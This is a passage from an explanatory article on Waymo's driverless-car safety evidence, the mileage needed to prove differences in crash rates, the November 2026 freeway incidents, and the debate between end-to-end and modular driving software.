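Waymo raises the human crash rate because people fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police, and adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the insurer-funded IIHS, supports the main finding. It counted only crashes that a person would normally report, and found 68% fewer of them over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, and 81% fewer injury crashes. Its results for all reportable crashes ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where it had little data.

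This is strong evidence that the whole system works on city streets, but it reveals very little about the effect of architecture. Waymo's cars also have lidar, radar, detailed maps and remote staff who can help, and any of these may account for part of the reduction. Waymo has changed its software throughout, as Bryan Reimer of MIT pointed out to Sataua, so the early miles may have been driven by rather different software. Other companies do not publish the mileage that IIHS would need to calculate their crash rates, so nobody can compare Waymo's record with that of a company with a different design.

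A fair comparison would test the two software designs in the same cars on the same streets. If one design had Waymo's present injury-crash rate and the other had half that rate, each would have to drive about 70 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at 95% confidence. If the second design's rate were only a tenth lower, each would have to drive about 2.2 billion miles.

It is harder still to show that autonomous cars cause fewer deaths. At one death per 100 million miles, roughly the rate on American roads, a developer would need about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars do better. That is more than Waymo had driven by June, and after a major software update it is unclear how many of the earlier miles still count. Evidence about parts of the system can help, because if an update changes only the planner, tests of the unchanged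 perception module remain useful, provided that its interface is stable. If the whole driver is a single network, the developer has to repeat the tests of the whole driver after retraining, mostly in simulation.

Crash rates can also miss a specific weakness. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco. In another incident, a car tried to get around police vehicles that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways six days later, calling them an "imminent hazard". Similar incidents in May had already led to corrections. According to Waymo, the latest incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so its injury figures would not have included them. The human benchmark also leaves out freeways. A safety case of the kind UL 4600 describes would need to count such intrusions as well as crashes.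 To correct them, engineers have to find out whether the car failed to detect the closure or detected it and drove in regardless. This is much easier if the system keeps an explicit record of what it perceived.

### The case for each design

Supporters of end-to-end driving argue that designers cannot list every detail that matters on a road. A fixed format for passing information from perception to the planner includes only the details its designers anticipated, and the planner cannot recover the rest. Waymo's move to fewer, larger models supports this argument because the company had tried a more modular approach for years.

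Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), two of Mobileye's leaders, reply in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* that learning from data slows down where it matters most for safety, and that end-to-end systems often need orders of magnitude more data for small improvements. If errors were inversely proportional to the amount of data, ten times as much data would cut them to a tenth. If they were inversely proportional to its fourth root, the same improvement would take 10,000 times as much. A modular designer who finds a missing detail can add it to the interface without waiting for more data, but this does not help with details nobody has noticed.

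The main argument for modular systems is that companies can prove how they work. Christian Senger, who runs Volkswagen's autonomous driving business, told Autocar in *A ride in UK's first autonomous taxi* that European regulators "will not accept end-to-end AI" because a company cannot prove how such a system works. Senger's vehicles use Mobileye's system, so he is also a competitor of end-to-end developers. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, made the related point in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models hallucinate and a car cannot retry after an error.

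Developers of end-to-end systems can argue that dividing a system into modules does not prove it safe either. A perception module that is a large neural network has no complete specification to verify it against, and a car can do something dangerous even when every module passes its own tests. Engineers can usually prove only a narrower claim about a simpler part, such as the braking rule of a protective function. That rule can be the same whether the car's path comes from ten modules or one network.
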